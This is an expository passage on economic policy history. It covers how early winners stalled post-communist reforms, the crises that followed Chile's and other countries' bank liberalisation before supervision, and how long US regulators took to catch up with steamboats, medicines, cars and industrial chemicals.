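Some people want the rule of law whatever their private interests, and they can have a disproportionate effect. If 10% of the owners in the example felt this way, the share opposed would fall from 67% to about 52%, and the chance of the rule of law would rise from 11% to 23%. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *The Transition Process in Postcommunist Societies*, point out that Poland had strong organisations outside the state, such as the Catholic Church and the Solidarity trade union, which could hold the government to account. Russia had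 few such organisations after 74 years of Communist Party rule.

People who got rich by theft may not support the rule of law even once they have wealth to protect, and Hoff and Stiglitz give two reasons. An owner who strips his firm's assets has a smaller stake in the country's future. The rule of law also depends on judges, regulators and the public seeing it as just, so a lawful state may be unable to protect people who got rich by theft. *Exiting a Lawless State* (2008) treats this inability to forgive theft as the critical obstacle. Their earlier working paper shows that the result can be inefficient even for the asset strippers.

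An owner who can send money abroad has even less need of good law at home. Russian owners could strip assets from firms in Russia, where the law was weak, and keep the proceeds abroad under stronger legal protection. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15–20 billion a year between 1995 and 2001, or about 5% of GDP.

Natural resources may also weaken support for the law, because oil and metals are easy to extract and sell. In countries where fuel and minerals made up less than a tenth of exports, about 40% of firms in a 1999 survey were not confident that the legal system would uphold their contracts and property rights. The share was 68% in countries where fuel and minerals made up more than a fifth. But the comparison covers only 14 countries, and Hoff and Stiglitz warn that weak law can also push an economy towards raw materials.

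The same survey shows how far institutions had caught up several years after privatisation. In Poland, 25% of firms lacked confidence in the legal system, compared with 55% in the Czech Republic and 73% in Russia. This is the order we would expect from the model, though many other differences between the three countries could also produce it.

### Why early winners stop reform halfway

The asset strippers in the model do not want the rule of law. *Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) describes people who wanted reform to start but not to finish. At the time, most political scientists worried about the losers from reform. Reform causes unemployment and higher prices before it brings benefits, so they expected angry voters to throw out the reformers and reverse their work. They usually advised shielding the government from voters until reform had created enough winners to defend the reforms.

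Hellman found that the main obstacles to further reform in post-communist countries came from the earliest and biggest winners, who profited from the gap between the reformed and unreformed parts of the economy. For example, some governments freed foreign trade while holding down the domestic price of oil. If a barrel costs $5 at home and sells for $15 abroad, a manager with access to both markets makes $10 on each one. He supports free trade, but he will fight a proposal to free the domestic price because it would eliminate his profit.

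Commercial bankers similarly opposed measures to bring down inflation because they made large profits in distorted financial markets. Managers who had become owners blocked effective rules on corporate governance. None of them wanted to go back to central planning. Governments decided on reforms one by one over several years, often between elections, which gave a small, rich group many chances to block the ones that threatened it.

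If Hellman is right, half-finished reforms should produce large gains for a few people and heavy losses for everyone else. He divided the countries not affected by war into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and the entry of private firms.

| Extent of reform | Fall in output, 1989–1994 | Rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 19% | 18% |
| Upper intermediate | 35% | 43% |
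| Lower intermediate | 43% | 53% |
| Slow | 28% | 30% |

The measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is higher when income is more concentrated. The two intermediate groups did worse than the slow reformers on both measures. Russia's Gini coefficient doubled, and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

Voters were much less of a threat to reform than most political scientists had expected. Voters in six of the more advanced countries removed reform governments, but by 1994 the liberalisation scores had fallen only twice, both times slightly. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 and remained one of the leading reformers. Countries with broader political rights had generally reformed further (a correlation of 0.78), as had those with larger governing coalitions (0.72). Hellman argues that this is because winners find it harder to control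 policy when more groups help make it.

He had no direct measure of the winners' power, and he acknowledges that his data cannot show what caused what. Most of his evidence concerns economic reform in general rather than supervision. The Czech Republic counts as an advanced reformer in his data despite its weak securities law. It was the only advanced reformer where the richest fifth gained as much as in the intermediate countries. It was also the only radical reformer with a secure government that had little need to share power.

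*Political Economy of Stalled Reforms* (2000) is more relevant to oversight. In it, Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee, who both worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examine which reforms the new business elites supported. From about 1995, the leading groups in Russia and some other countries favoured low inflation, partly because they owned banks that earned high interest on loans to the government. They also supported further privatisation because they could buy state firms cheaply. But they opposed open competition and a rule of law that applied equally to everyone. They would accept a stronger central bank, though not necessarily one that was better at supervising banks.

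Winners may support some public institutions and still resist those that would restrain them. Shleifer and Vishny were right that owners would lobby the government, but owners did not always want rules that protected others.

### Slantchev's test

*The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev 2005) uses data on 25 post-communist countries from 1989 to 1999 to test whether the losers or the winners from reform are the main threat to it. If losers are the main threat, reform should go worse in democracies, under short-lived governments and when unemployment is high. If winners are the main threat, democracies should do better because they can restrain the winners.

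Slantchev measured the success of reform by inflation and by the change in income per head since 1987. He adjusted for war, foreign investment, trade with the European Union (EU) and each country's initial income. His estimates imply that an otherwise typical country would have inflation of about 55% as a democracy and over 110% under authoritarian rule. Its income per head would fall by less than 24% as a democracy and by around 32% under authoritarian rule.

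Higher unemployment was associated with lower inflation and better growth, the opposite of what the theory about losers predicts. Coalitions controlled inflation better than single parties did, with expected rates of 42% under four-party governments and 88% under single-party ones. Longer government tenure was associated with better results, as the theory predicts, but mostly in authoritarian countries, where voters' anger should matter least.

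Slantchev concludes that the evidence strongly supports Hellman. The evidence does weaken the case for shielding reformers from voters, but we can learn less from it about the winners, because Slantchev had no measure of their influence and inferred it from how democratic each country was. Inflation and growth are also poor measures of whether a country has a working supervisor. The Czech Republic, for example, kept inflation fairly low while investment funds were stripping its companies of assets.

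### The case for moving fast

The best evidence for reforming first comes from comparing countries over a longer period. Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy reviewed 25 years of post-communist reform in a 2016 study for the Cato Institute, a free-market research organisation. They found that the countries that freed their economies fastest also ended up with better institutions, and that no country built good institutions before freeing its markets.

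The governments of Belarus and Uzbekistan often said that markets needed proper foundations before they could work well, but neither built them. A central objection to waiting in the Cato Institute study is that a ruling elite can use the promise of better institutions to keep its privileges. Delay also gave insiders more time to profit from controlled prices and special licences. The slower-reforming former Soviet republics had 0.485 billionaires per million people, compared with 0.255 in Central and Eastern Europe and 0.11 in the Baltic states.

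This partly agrees with Hellman, who also found that half-finished reforms did the most damage. A government that frees domestic prices and foreign trade together doesn't create a gap between them that winners would later defend. On this view, faster reform limits how much the winners can gain before the rules are complete.

The alternative is to reform step by step. In a 2004 debate in Finance & Development, the IMF's magazine, the economist John McMillan argued that reforms depend on one another in ways nobody can fully predict. Privatisation, for instance, may fail without well-regulated financial markets to keep managers in check. He preferred China's method of testing reforms on a small scale and expanding those that worked. Oleh Havrylyshyn replied that China could create new industries with workers from its huge farm sector, while the Soviet bloc had to shrink its state industry to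 free up workers. He added that the collapse of communist governments had made slow, centrally managed reform politically risky, and he counted eight successes among nine rapid reformers.

Havrylyshyn nonetheless admitted in that debate that privatising too fast had been a mistake in some countries, because it created owners powerful enough to capture the state. He also cited World Bank research that identified ten captured states in 1998. By his count, at least seven of them had reformed gradually.

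Russia complicates the comparison because researchers classify it differently. Havrylyshyn counted it as a rapid reformer in 2004, to give his critics the benefit of the doubt. In the 2016 study, he and his co-authors called it an "aborted big-bang" because the government had reversed some of its early reforms. There is a reasonable case for this label, but it removes the best-known failure from the list of rapid reformers. The general pattern holds even when Russia is counted as a rapid reformer, as it was in 2004.

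Another difficulty is that the Cato Institute study's main index of institutions includes large-scale privatisation, along with competition policy, banking reform, securities markets and corporate governance. A country could raise its score by giving away its factories, even if it had nobody to supervise the new owners. This may make the link between fast reform and good institutions look stronger than it is. But the study finds a similar ranking with separate measures of corruption and the rule of law, so the index cannot fully explain the link.

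The study also does not show that early liberalisation caused the better institutions. Havrylyshyn and his co-authors suggest that leaders committed to free markets were also committed to building institutions later. If so, political commitment could explain both the early liberalisation and the better institutions, and a less committed government would not get the same institutions by liberalising as quickly. They also concede that nobody can strictly disprove the case for building institutions first, because no country tried it across its whole economy.

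Poland came close to building oversight first in one market, by creating its securities commission before stock trading began. The study presents Poland as a leading case of rapid reform. Poland did free prices and trade rapidly, but the study also notes that it long delayed privatising its large state enterprises. Freeing the price of bread creates far less need for a supervisor than distributing shares in thousands of companies. A government can therefore free prices quickly and still wait for a supervisor before it distributes shares.

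Knyazeva and co-authors (2013) found that the profitability of privatised firms depended most directly on protecting investors from expropriation and enforcing contracts. In *Ideology, institutions, and economic growth*, Koffmann Jopia and Galilea Aranda (2025) compared 113 countries between 1995 and 2022. A ten-point rise in a country's score for property rights, government integrity and the courts was associated with about 8% higher income per head. Market liberalisation had no clear link with income once they accounted for these core institutions. These are correlations and do not test which should come first, but they make it harder to argue that institutions can safely stay weak for long.

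### Normal countries

Some economists doubt that there was much failure to explain. *Normal Countries* (Shleifer and Treisman, 2014) argues that most post-communist countries had come to resemble others at the same level of income. In surveys from 2010 to 2013, 23% of people who had dealt with officials in the average post-communist country reported paying a bribe, compared with 28% elsewhere. By 2013, 22 of the 29 post-communist countries scored high enough to count as democracies.

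Shleifer and Treisman also found that radical reformers lost less output in total. Their output fell slightly further over the first three years than that of gradual reformers, but recovered much sooner. The total loss before recovery was about 40% larger for gradual reformers and about 140% larger for slow reformers. Russia is counted as a radical reformer, so this result does not depend on leaving it out.

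Their comparison corrects some gloomy accounts of the 1990s, but it is a weak test of whether institutions caught up. If weak institutions keep a country poor, comparing it only with other poor countries hides the damage. Corruption that is typical for a country's income level can still be a serious problem. An earlier version of the argument likened Russia's weak investor protection to that of the nineteenth-century United States. Hoff and Stiglitz replied that American courts of that period enforced contracts well, while Russian managers who enriched themselves at their companies' expense could claim, sometimes correctly, that they had broken no law.

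Shleifer and Treisman admit they were far too optimistic about Russian politics. Ten years earlier they had expected a middle path between stronger democracy and authoritarian rule, but the president chose authoritarian rule. They also found that countries tended to become more like their nearest non-communist neighbours, with the Baltic states moving towards Finland and Central Asia towards Iran and Afghanistan. Many rapid reformers were close to rich democracies, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing lessons from their success.

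### The pull of the European Union

Many of these countries also wanted to join the EU, which their nearest rich neighbours belonged to. The EU expected candidates to have competitive markets, transparency and the rule of law. This gave their governments a reason to build institutions even if powerful owners at home did not want them.

Slovakia shows how this pressure could work. Its government under Vladimír Mečiar carried out few reforms, and the EU warned that the country might lose its place among the first new members. In autumn 1998, voters replaced Mečiar with a reformist government, partly because of that warning. Bulgaria and Romania had also improved greatly by 2013, which the Cato Institute study attributes mainly to their membership talks.

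The EU's influence cannot fully explain the reforms. The Baltic states began far-reaching reforms before they entered the accession process in 1995, and candidates still had to want membership enough to meet its terms. In Slantchev's analysis, trade with the EU had at most a weak link with inflation and none with growth, though trade is a poor measure of the pressure of membership talks. He suggests that the EU may have helped mainly by insisting on democracy.

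Some researchers think that reform slowed after countries joined the EU. The Cato Institute study calls this criticism overstated, because the new members had reached about the same standard of law as successful East Asian economies at similar income levels. But a slowdown would make sense, because the EU could withhold membership until a candidate made changes, and it lost that leverage when the candidate joined.

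### When catching up was more likely

Owners were more likely to accept oversight when their income came from running a business rather than from quick, one-off gains. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee expected this change to happen gradually, as cheap state property and price gaps ran out. They saw early signs in 2000, when Russian and Ukrainian firms were using less barter, which had often hidden theft. They compared the owners to the American robber barons of the late nineteenth century, who came to value laws that protected their fortunes, although the government also forced change on them by breaking up monopolies.

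According to *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, some economists credited Russia's oligarchs with driving recovery and institutional reform after 1999, because only they were strong enough to stand up to a corrupt bureaucracy. Others thought the oligarchs had stripped firms of their assets and discredited private property. In 2016, Havrylyshyn and his co-authors doubted that the predicted demand for law had appeared. They concluded that the oligarchs' informal power had given them all the protection they needed. If so, owners are more likely to want impartial courts when they can't get special treatment from officials.

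Reform could also come from people outside the winning group. Bulgaria was the leading example of a captured state outside the former Soviet Union until an economic crisis in 1996. A reformist government won power the following winter, stabilised the economy and appears to have made the dominant business groups follow the rules. After its 2003 revolution, Georgia improved from 134th place in an international corruption ranking in 2004 to 51st in 2012. But popular uprisings in Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005 did not bring a similar change of economic direction, so a new government alone was not enough.

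Foreign competitors or a politically influential middle class could weaken the winners' position. International lenders could make loans conditional on reform, but Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee thought this worked best when a government already wanted the changes. They advised reformers who lacked the power to defeat the winners to keep building regulatory bodies, commercial law and knowledge of how markets work, even if slowly, so that these would be ready when the winners' influence weakened.

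## What happened when banks were freed before they were supervised?

Banks lend out most of their depositors' money, so a bank that makes bad loans can lose people's savings. In the decades after the Second World War, most governments controlled banks tightly. They capped interest rates and the growth of lending, made banks hold government debt, and restricted who could open a bank. From the 1970s, many governments removed these limits, a change called financial liberalisation, often before they had supervisors who could judge whether a bank's loans were safe.

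Governments had often used the controls to borrow cheaply or favour particular industries, and safety was partly a side effect. But the controls did keep banks away from risky loans, so removing the controls made skilled supervisors more necessary.

### How freer lending can end in a crisis

A cap on interest rates discourages banks from lending to risky borrowers. If one borrower in ten repays nothing, a bank must charge everyone about 11% to get its money back, so it loses money on these loans under a cap of 8%. Once the government lifts the cap, the bank can charge 15% and earn about 3.5% on average. Some of these loans pay for good projects that nobody would have funded before. But a recession makes many risky borrowers default at once, so spreading loans among them doesn't protect the bank.

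Credit then grows quickly, and much of it goes into property. As prices rise, the same building can secure a larger loan, and the extra lending pushes prices up further.

New competitors also cut into profits. A bank that expects years of easy profits has a reason to be careful, because it would lose them if it failed. When those profits shrink, its owners have less to lose from a gamble. Depositors or the government bear any losses beyond what the owners invested. *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 1998) found partial support for this in the financial statements of banks from 80 countries. Banks earned a lower return on their owners' money in liberalised systems, but their interest margins were not clearly different.

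Bad loans are hard to spot during a boom, because few borrowers default and a bank can help those in trouble by adding their unpaid interest to the loan. Under the old controls, a supervisor could check a bank's interest rates and lending against the legal limits. After liberalisation, the supervisor had to judge whether borrowers could repay years later, and whether the bank could survive if many did not.

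Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache argue that bankers and supervisors acquire their skills only gradually, through practice. If so, a government can't fully train its supervisors before it frees any banks. But it can free banks slowly enough for supervisors to learn, much as Poland's securities commission learned on a small stock exchange.

### McKinnon's order

The case for freeing banks drew heavily on the economists Ronald McKinnon and Edward Shaw, who in 1973 described how controls on banks harmed developing countries. Governments there often held interest rates below inflation. A saver who earned 10% while prices rose by 30% lost about 15% of their money's purchasing power in a year, so people kept less in banks and banks had less to lend. McKinnon and Shaw called this financial repression, and expected saving and growth to rise when it ended.

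McKinnon later advised governments to stabilise the economy, mainly by controlling inflation and public borrowing, before freeing their banks. Banks take short-term deposits and make longer-term loans, so they lose money when interest rates jump, and rates jump more in an unstable economy. *Good-bye Financial Repression, Hello Financial Crash* (Diaz-Alejandro, 1985) also cites McKinnon's work for the common view that some limits on moving money abroad should remain during the transition.

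This order is more about the economy than about supervision, and following it did not remove the danger. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found that crises were more likely in liberalised systems even after accounting for inflation, growth and interest rates. Chile had almost no budget deficit for several years before its banks collapsed.

### Chile frees its banks

When Chile's military government began its reforms after taking power in 1973, the banking system was fully nationalised. The government returned most of the banks to their former owners or auctioned them, offering buyers generous credit. According to Diaz-Alejandro, it apparently made little effort to check whether the new owners knew anything about banking. It also freed interest rates and let finance companies, called *financieras*, operate with almost no restrictions or supervision.

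Chile had a bank supervisor, the Superintendency of Banks, governed by a 1975 law. But in 1977 hardly anyone was inspecting banks' loans, and the Superintendency did not receive significant regulatory powers until 1981. Diaz-Alejandro suggests that officials either lacked trained staff or wrongly believed that banks needed no more watching than butcher's shops. He points out that a bank, unlike a butcher who sells for cash, has to care about a customer's reputation because it depends on a promise to repay.

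The government expected the fear of bankruptcy to keep banks careful, and repeatedly warned depositors that it would not rescue them. In 1977 an important bank, Banco Osorno, got into serious trouble. The authorities feared its failure would frighten off foreign lenders, so they rescued the bank and all its depositors. They then repeated the warning, but depositors and lenders now had good reason to expect another rescue. Banks could therefore easily attract money for risky lending, and there was still no effective supervision to limit the risk.

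Business groups bought banks and used them to finance their own companies. By late 1982 many banks had lent a quarter or more of their resources to affiliated firms, and the two largest groups controlled the two largest private banks. Such loans are hard for a supervisor to judge from a bank's reports, because the same owner controls the lender and the borrower and has little reason to admit that a loan has gone bad.

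In 1979 Chile fixed its exchange rate at 39 pesos to the dollar and relaxed the limits on borrowing abroad. Foreign money poured in, and by 1981 the current account deficit, the gap between what the country spent abroad and what it earned there, had reached 14% of national output. Montiel writes in *Chile 1982* that a large share of the foreign loans went directly to private banks and companies, whereas in most of Latin America governments had done most of the foreign borrowing. National saving, which McKinnon and Shaw had expected to rise, fell from 16.3% of output in the 1960s to 12.4% between 1975 and 1981.

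The Superintendency began to catch up at the height of the boom. In February 1980 it started to classify the 30 main debtors of each bank by risk, and by April 1981 it wanted 400 classified. Even so, the banks' figures gave little idea of the coming losses. In *Chilean Banking Crisis of the 1980s*, Sanhueza (2001) found that the institutions that later had to close had recorded bad debts of 1% to 12% of their loans, but their eventual losses were 30% to 120%. He suggests that either the banks had measured their bad loans poorly or the liquidators recovered very little. The losses also include the cost of liquidation, so weak supervision explains only part of the gap.

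### The crash and the new banking law

Trouble first appeared in 1981, when the sugar company CRAV stopped paying its debts. In November the central bank had to intervene in two important private banks and several *financieras* (finance companies). The government abandoned the fixed exchange rate in June 1982, and by January 1983 a dollar cost 74 to 80 pesos, so for anyone who earned pesos and owed dollars, the debt had about doubled in pesos. National output fell by about 14% in 1982.

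In January 1983 Chilean authorities intervened in five banks, closed three and put two under direct supervision. Banks' bad assets had risen from 11% of their capital and reserves at the end of 1980 to 113% in May 1983, more than enough to wipe out the owners' money. The trouble affected about 60% of the banking system's total portfolio, according to Larrain's *How the 1981-83 Chilean banking crisis was handled*.

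The public paid for much of the damage. Between 1982 and 1986 the Superintendency closed 16 banks and finance companies that made up a fifth of the financial system. Sanhueza estimates that the closures cost 10.6% of GDP. The central bank also bought bad loans from other banks, at a cost of 6.7% of GDP, and required those banks to buy the loans back over time. Banks could not distribute profits until they had done so (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Financial Crisis*, 2008). The government also took over the foreign debts of private banks, after telling lenders that it would not be responsible for them.

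Chile strengthened supervision in a new banking law in 1986, about twelve years after it began to free its banks and after a crisis in which rescues alone cost about 17% of GDP. In *Origins and Resolution of a Banking Crisis*, Hernández credits the country with building a strong financial sector that avoided the turmoil in other emerging economies in 1995 and 1997–98.

Economists disagree about how far liberalisation was to blame. According to *Banking failures in Chile during the period of financial liberalisation* (Araya Gómez, 1996), some say that no banking system could have withstood a fall in output of nearly 15%. Others reply that liberalisation had already determined how well the banks could cope with such a shock. The timing gives the critics of liberalisation some support, since two important banks were in a critical state seven months before the devaluation. But most of the increase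 in bad loans came later, and Diaz-Alejandro himself thought the exchange rate policy did much to make the depression so severe. A better supervisor could have limited loans to affiliates and borrowing in dollars, but could not have held the exchange rate at 39 pesos to the dollar.

### Evidence from 18 rich countries

Many other countries had a banking crisis after liberalising. In research cited in *Regulation, financial crises and liberalization traps*, Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart found that liberalisation came before about 70% of the banking crises in their sample. Liberalisation was common, which makes that share less striking. In the data used by Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, liberalised systems had 78% of the crises but also made up 63% of the observations.

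In *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*, Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026) traced the effects of liberalisation in 18 advanced economies over a much longer period, from just after the Second World War to 2020. They used roughly 1,200 sources to answer 21 yes-or-no questions about banking rules for every country and year. They identified 386 policy changes, of which 279 freed banks and 107 restricted them. Nine of the questions concern rules that directly limit the supply of credit, such as ceilings on lending, controls on loan rates and barriers to new banks.

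They then estimated what happened after each change, adjusting for growth, inflation, exchange rates and other economic conditions. Freeing a single credit-supply rule had these average effects:

| Years after the change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | GDP per head about 0.7% higher; cumulative crisis risk 2.8 percentage points higher |
| 5 | Real private credit about 3.5% higher |
| 8 | GDP per head back on trend; cumulative crisis risk about 10 percentage points higher |

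Relaxing three or more of these rules together raised credit by over 12% in five years. Other kinds of liberalisation, such as letting banks do investment banking, had a much weaker link to both credit and crises.

In a typical year, the risk that a crisis would start was 1.9%. Over eight years that adds up to about 14%, so an extra 10 percentage points raises the risk to roughly one in four. In the first two years, hardly any of the extra risk appears, but output is already growing faster. A government that judges the reform by its early results will see a success and may think a stronger supervisor is unnecessary.

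Governments may also free banks when they expect strong growth, in which case the reform would not be the cause of the boom. Grimm and colleagues therefore looked for changes unrelated to economic conditions. In 1958, for example, Germany's constitutional court struck down a rule that new pharmacies had to be economically necessary, and another court then applied the same reasoning to bank branches. The researchers found 17 such changes, and a liberalisation of this kind was followed by about 8.5% more credit over five years.

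They also compared ten major liberalisations with combinations of similar countries that had not reformed. The risk of a crisis within ten years was about 29 percentage points higher in the countries that liberalised. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect is in the same direction as in the larger analysis.

The study measures liberalisation, not whether supervision came before or after it. It records whether certain rules existed, but not how strict or well enforced they were. It therefore cannot show whether a country that trained its supervisors first would have avoided the extra risk. But all 18 countries were advanced economies, so a fairly capable state does not seem to have been enough to prevent that risk.

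### Is the growth worth the crises?

A reform that makes crises more likely may still leave people better off. Grimm and colleagues estimated consumption over 15 years with and without relaxing one rule on credit supply. They based the losses from a crisis on data from 82 past crises. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how much people dislike risk.

Economists measure this dislike with a number called relative risk aversion. A person with a value of 0 cares only about average consumption, and a person with a higher value would give up more to avoid a gamble. For example, a person with a value of 2 would give up 1% of consumption to avoid an even chance of consuming 10% more or 10% less, and a person with a value of 7.2 would give up about 3.4%.

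Grimm and colleagues found that liberalisation raises welfare if relative risk aversion is below 7.2. It is between 1 and 3 in experiments and most models of the whole economy, so by that standard the reform was worth the extra crises. If risk aversion is 1, relaxing one rule is worth as much as a permanent 0.3% rise in consumption. However, models that explain share prices often need values above 7.2.

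The calculation treats the whole country as one typical consumer. This may make liberalisation look better than it was, because real crises do the most harm to people who lose their jobs or savings. The calculation also compares only lifting the restrictions on banks with keeping them, and omits the option of building a supervisor before lifting them. Waiting a few years to do that could be better than either choice if supervision prevented most of the extra crises without stopping the growth. If it prevented few of them, waiting would only postpone the gains.

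Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann made a stronger case for accepting crises. In their theory, easier borrowing lets firms invest more but also encourages them to take the same risks as one another, so the economy grows faster on average but occasionally crashes. Grimm and colleagues report that the three found higher long-run growth in countries that had freed their stock markets, despite a higher risk of crisis. Freeing stock markets is different from freeing bank lending, which may be why Grimm and colleagues found no lasting gain in output.

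The gains also depended on how harsh the old controls had been. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache looked separately at countries where interest rates had been below inflation. In those countries, liberalisation was associated with a larger financial system, and they estimate that this added 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth even when a banking crisis followed. Where interest rates had already been above inflation, the benefit to the financial system and the damage from a crisis roughly cancelled out. They call these results tentative, but the findings suggest that countries with the harshest controls lose the most from a long wait for supervisors.

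### How institutions changed the risk

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache also tested whether liberalisation was less dangerous in countries with good institutions. They followed 53 countries from 1980 to 1995 and counted a country as liberalised from the first year it freed some interest rates. They estimated how the effect of liberalisation on crisis risk varied with income per head and with five ratings of institutions, including respect for the law, contract enforcement and corruption.

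Better scores on each of the six measures reduced the danger of a crisis after liberalisation, and the result was statistically significant for five. For law and order, which is rated from 0 to 6, the estimates imply that liberalisation multiplied the odds of a crisis by about six in a country with the lowest score and by about 1.7 in one with a score of 3. In a country with the highest score, it made a crisis less likely.

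The extra risk did not appear at once. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no significant effect when they counted only the first three years after liberalisation. A government could therefore have a few years after freeing its banks to finish building a supervisor before crises became more likely. But the banks would be making many of their worst loans in those years. A supervisor that started work in the fourth year could restrain new lending, but would still have to deal with the loans already made.

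Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache advise governments to develop institutions early and to liberalise gradually. Their ratings measure how well a country enforces its laws in general, not the quality of its bank supervisors. Like the comparison of Russian regions, their findings are better evidence for having a capable state before a reform than for having a specialised watchdog.

### Did powerful supervisors make banks safer?

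Barth, Caprio and Levine surveyed bank regulators in 107 countries, mostly in 1999, for *Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2002). They scored each supervisor's legal powers, such as the power to restructure a troubled bank or declare it insolvent. They also recorded how independent each supervisor was and how long its staff had worked there.

Countries with more powerful bank supervisors did not have fewer banking crises or bad loans. Powerful supervisors also did not offset the risk from generous deposit insurance, which makes depositors less careful about where they put their money. Respect for the law offset some of that risk. Rules that helped private investors monitor banks, including compulsory audits and disclosure, were associated with more lending and fewer bad loans, but not with fewer crises.

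One possible reason is that officials use their powers to help friends or collect bribes. Barth and colleagues found more corruption in countries with more powerful bank supervisors, though the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. If this explanation is right, a government that gives a new supervisor strong powers before it can control corruption may gain little safety.

The survey by Barth and colleagues is less useful for judging what happens when supervisors come first. It describes rules at about the end of the 1990s, but the crises took place in the late 1980s and the 1990s. A government that strengthened its supervisor after a crisis would therefore appear in the data as having both a strong supervisor and a crisis. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, and found little change over time in the few rules they could trace back. Their scores also cover legal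 powers that a supervisor may rarely use.

*Financial liberalization and bank risk taking*, a study of how regulation affects stability after liberalisation, found that official supervision was effective in developing countries but not in developed ones. This is some evidence against the idea that powerful supervisors are useful only where institutions are already strong.

A 2011 change in American banking makes it easier to isolate the effect of stricter supervision. The United States abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen about a tenth of the country's deposit-taking institutions, and moved those institutions to stricter supervisors. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that these banks then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% on average, although critics worry that strict supervision stops banks from lending. The increase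 came mainly from banks with plenty of capital, and especially from those that had changed how they were managed.

Granja and Leuz suggest that stricter supervisors pushed banks to correct weaknesses in their management and lending. Their result concerns lending rather than crises, and these banks had never been without a supervisor. But it shows that a government can replace a lenient supervisor with a stricter one long after an industry has grown up, without cutting off credit. The United States did this only after the 2008 financial crisis.

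## How long have regulators taken to catch up with new technologies?

Chile took about twelve years to strengthen bank supervision after it began to deregulate its banks, and the Czech Republic took more than four years to create an independent securities commission. Both could copy supervisors that already worked elsewhere, but governments facing a new technology often have no such model, and companies rarely wait for permission to sell it. In the United States, regulators took decades to catch up with four technologies.

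| Technology | Start of wide use | First major recorded harm | First law | First body with real power | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1810s | 1816, boiler explosion on the *Washington* | 1838 | 1852, federal steamboat inspectors | Nearly 40 years |
| Medicines | Before 1848 | No clear first case | 1848 for imports, 1906 for the home market | 1938, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | At least 90 years |
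| Cars | About 1910 | 1899, first pedestrian death | 1901 in Connecticut, 1966 for national safety standards | 1966, national road safety agency | About 55 years |
| Industrial chemicals | 1940s | Gradual, with no single event | 1976 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): 1976 for new chemicals, 2016 for existing ones | About 30 years for new chemicals, 70 for existing ones |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. For cars, the table counts from about 1910, when mass production was beginning. Police Chief Magazine's *NHTSA*, a column by the head of the road safety agency, counts 70 years, starting with the first American crash in 1896, when a motor vehicle hit a cyclist in New York. The first pedestrian death came three years later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*. States soon set speed limits and licensed drivers,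 but no national agency could set general safety standards for the cars themselves until 1966. Road deaths had reached a record 41,000 in 1962.

Medicines are older than any regulator, so the table counts from 1848, the date an FDA list of drug laws gives for the first act on drug imports. A 1906 law turned the FDA's predecessor from a scientific bureau into a regulator that could act against false labels but could not keep untested drugs off the market. If power over labels counts as real power, the count ends in 1906 and the catch-up time falls to 58 years.

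### Two steamboat laws

Engineers built steamboats before anyone understood why boilers burst. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but a bill in Congress did not pass. After about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid for research in which a team from Philadelphia's Franklin Institute blew up test boilers in a quarry. Alabama had required inspections since 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they applied only within each state. Congress passed a national law in July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people.

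*Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why that law failed. It created no agency, and federal judges appointed part-time inspectors, who needed no particular training. Boat owners paid the inspectors five dollars for inspecting a boat and another five for certifying its boilers. An owner who expected trouble could take the boat to a more lenient inspector in another district. The law also allowed manslaughter charges against careless captains and engineers, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years. They won nine, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

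Congress replaced this arrangement in August 1852. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee local inspectors on fixed salaries. The inspectors could board without notice, order repairs and refuse to license a boat. An owner could no longer escape a repair order by going to another district. Each year the inspectors tested every boat's boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers.

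The new board first met in October 1852 and had issued a substantial set of rules by 1 January 1853, when the law took effect. Setting up the institution took about four months, and nearly all of the delay came before Congress decided to create it. Several of the first supervising inspectors came from the steamboat trade, where most of the expertise was. The Boston inspector had been tried for manslaughter and acquitted after 15 passengers drowned in a steamboat race.

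Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far people travelled. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Their yearly figures give these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837 | 45 | 437 | 22.0 |
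| 1839–1843, after the first law | 39 | 316 | 8.1 |
| 1848–1852 | 69 | 899 | 10.6 |
| 1853–1857, after the second law | 29 | 232 | 1.9 |
| 1858–1860 | 18 | 346 | 4.2 |

Deaths fell by about three-quarters in the five years after the second law, although people travelled nearly 50% farther. Deaths rose later in the decade because each explosion killed more people, though explosions stayed rare. The Treasury published figures at the time that showed a larger drop, from 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law to 315 in the five years after. But the figure of 1,571 came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did.

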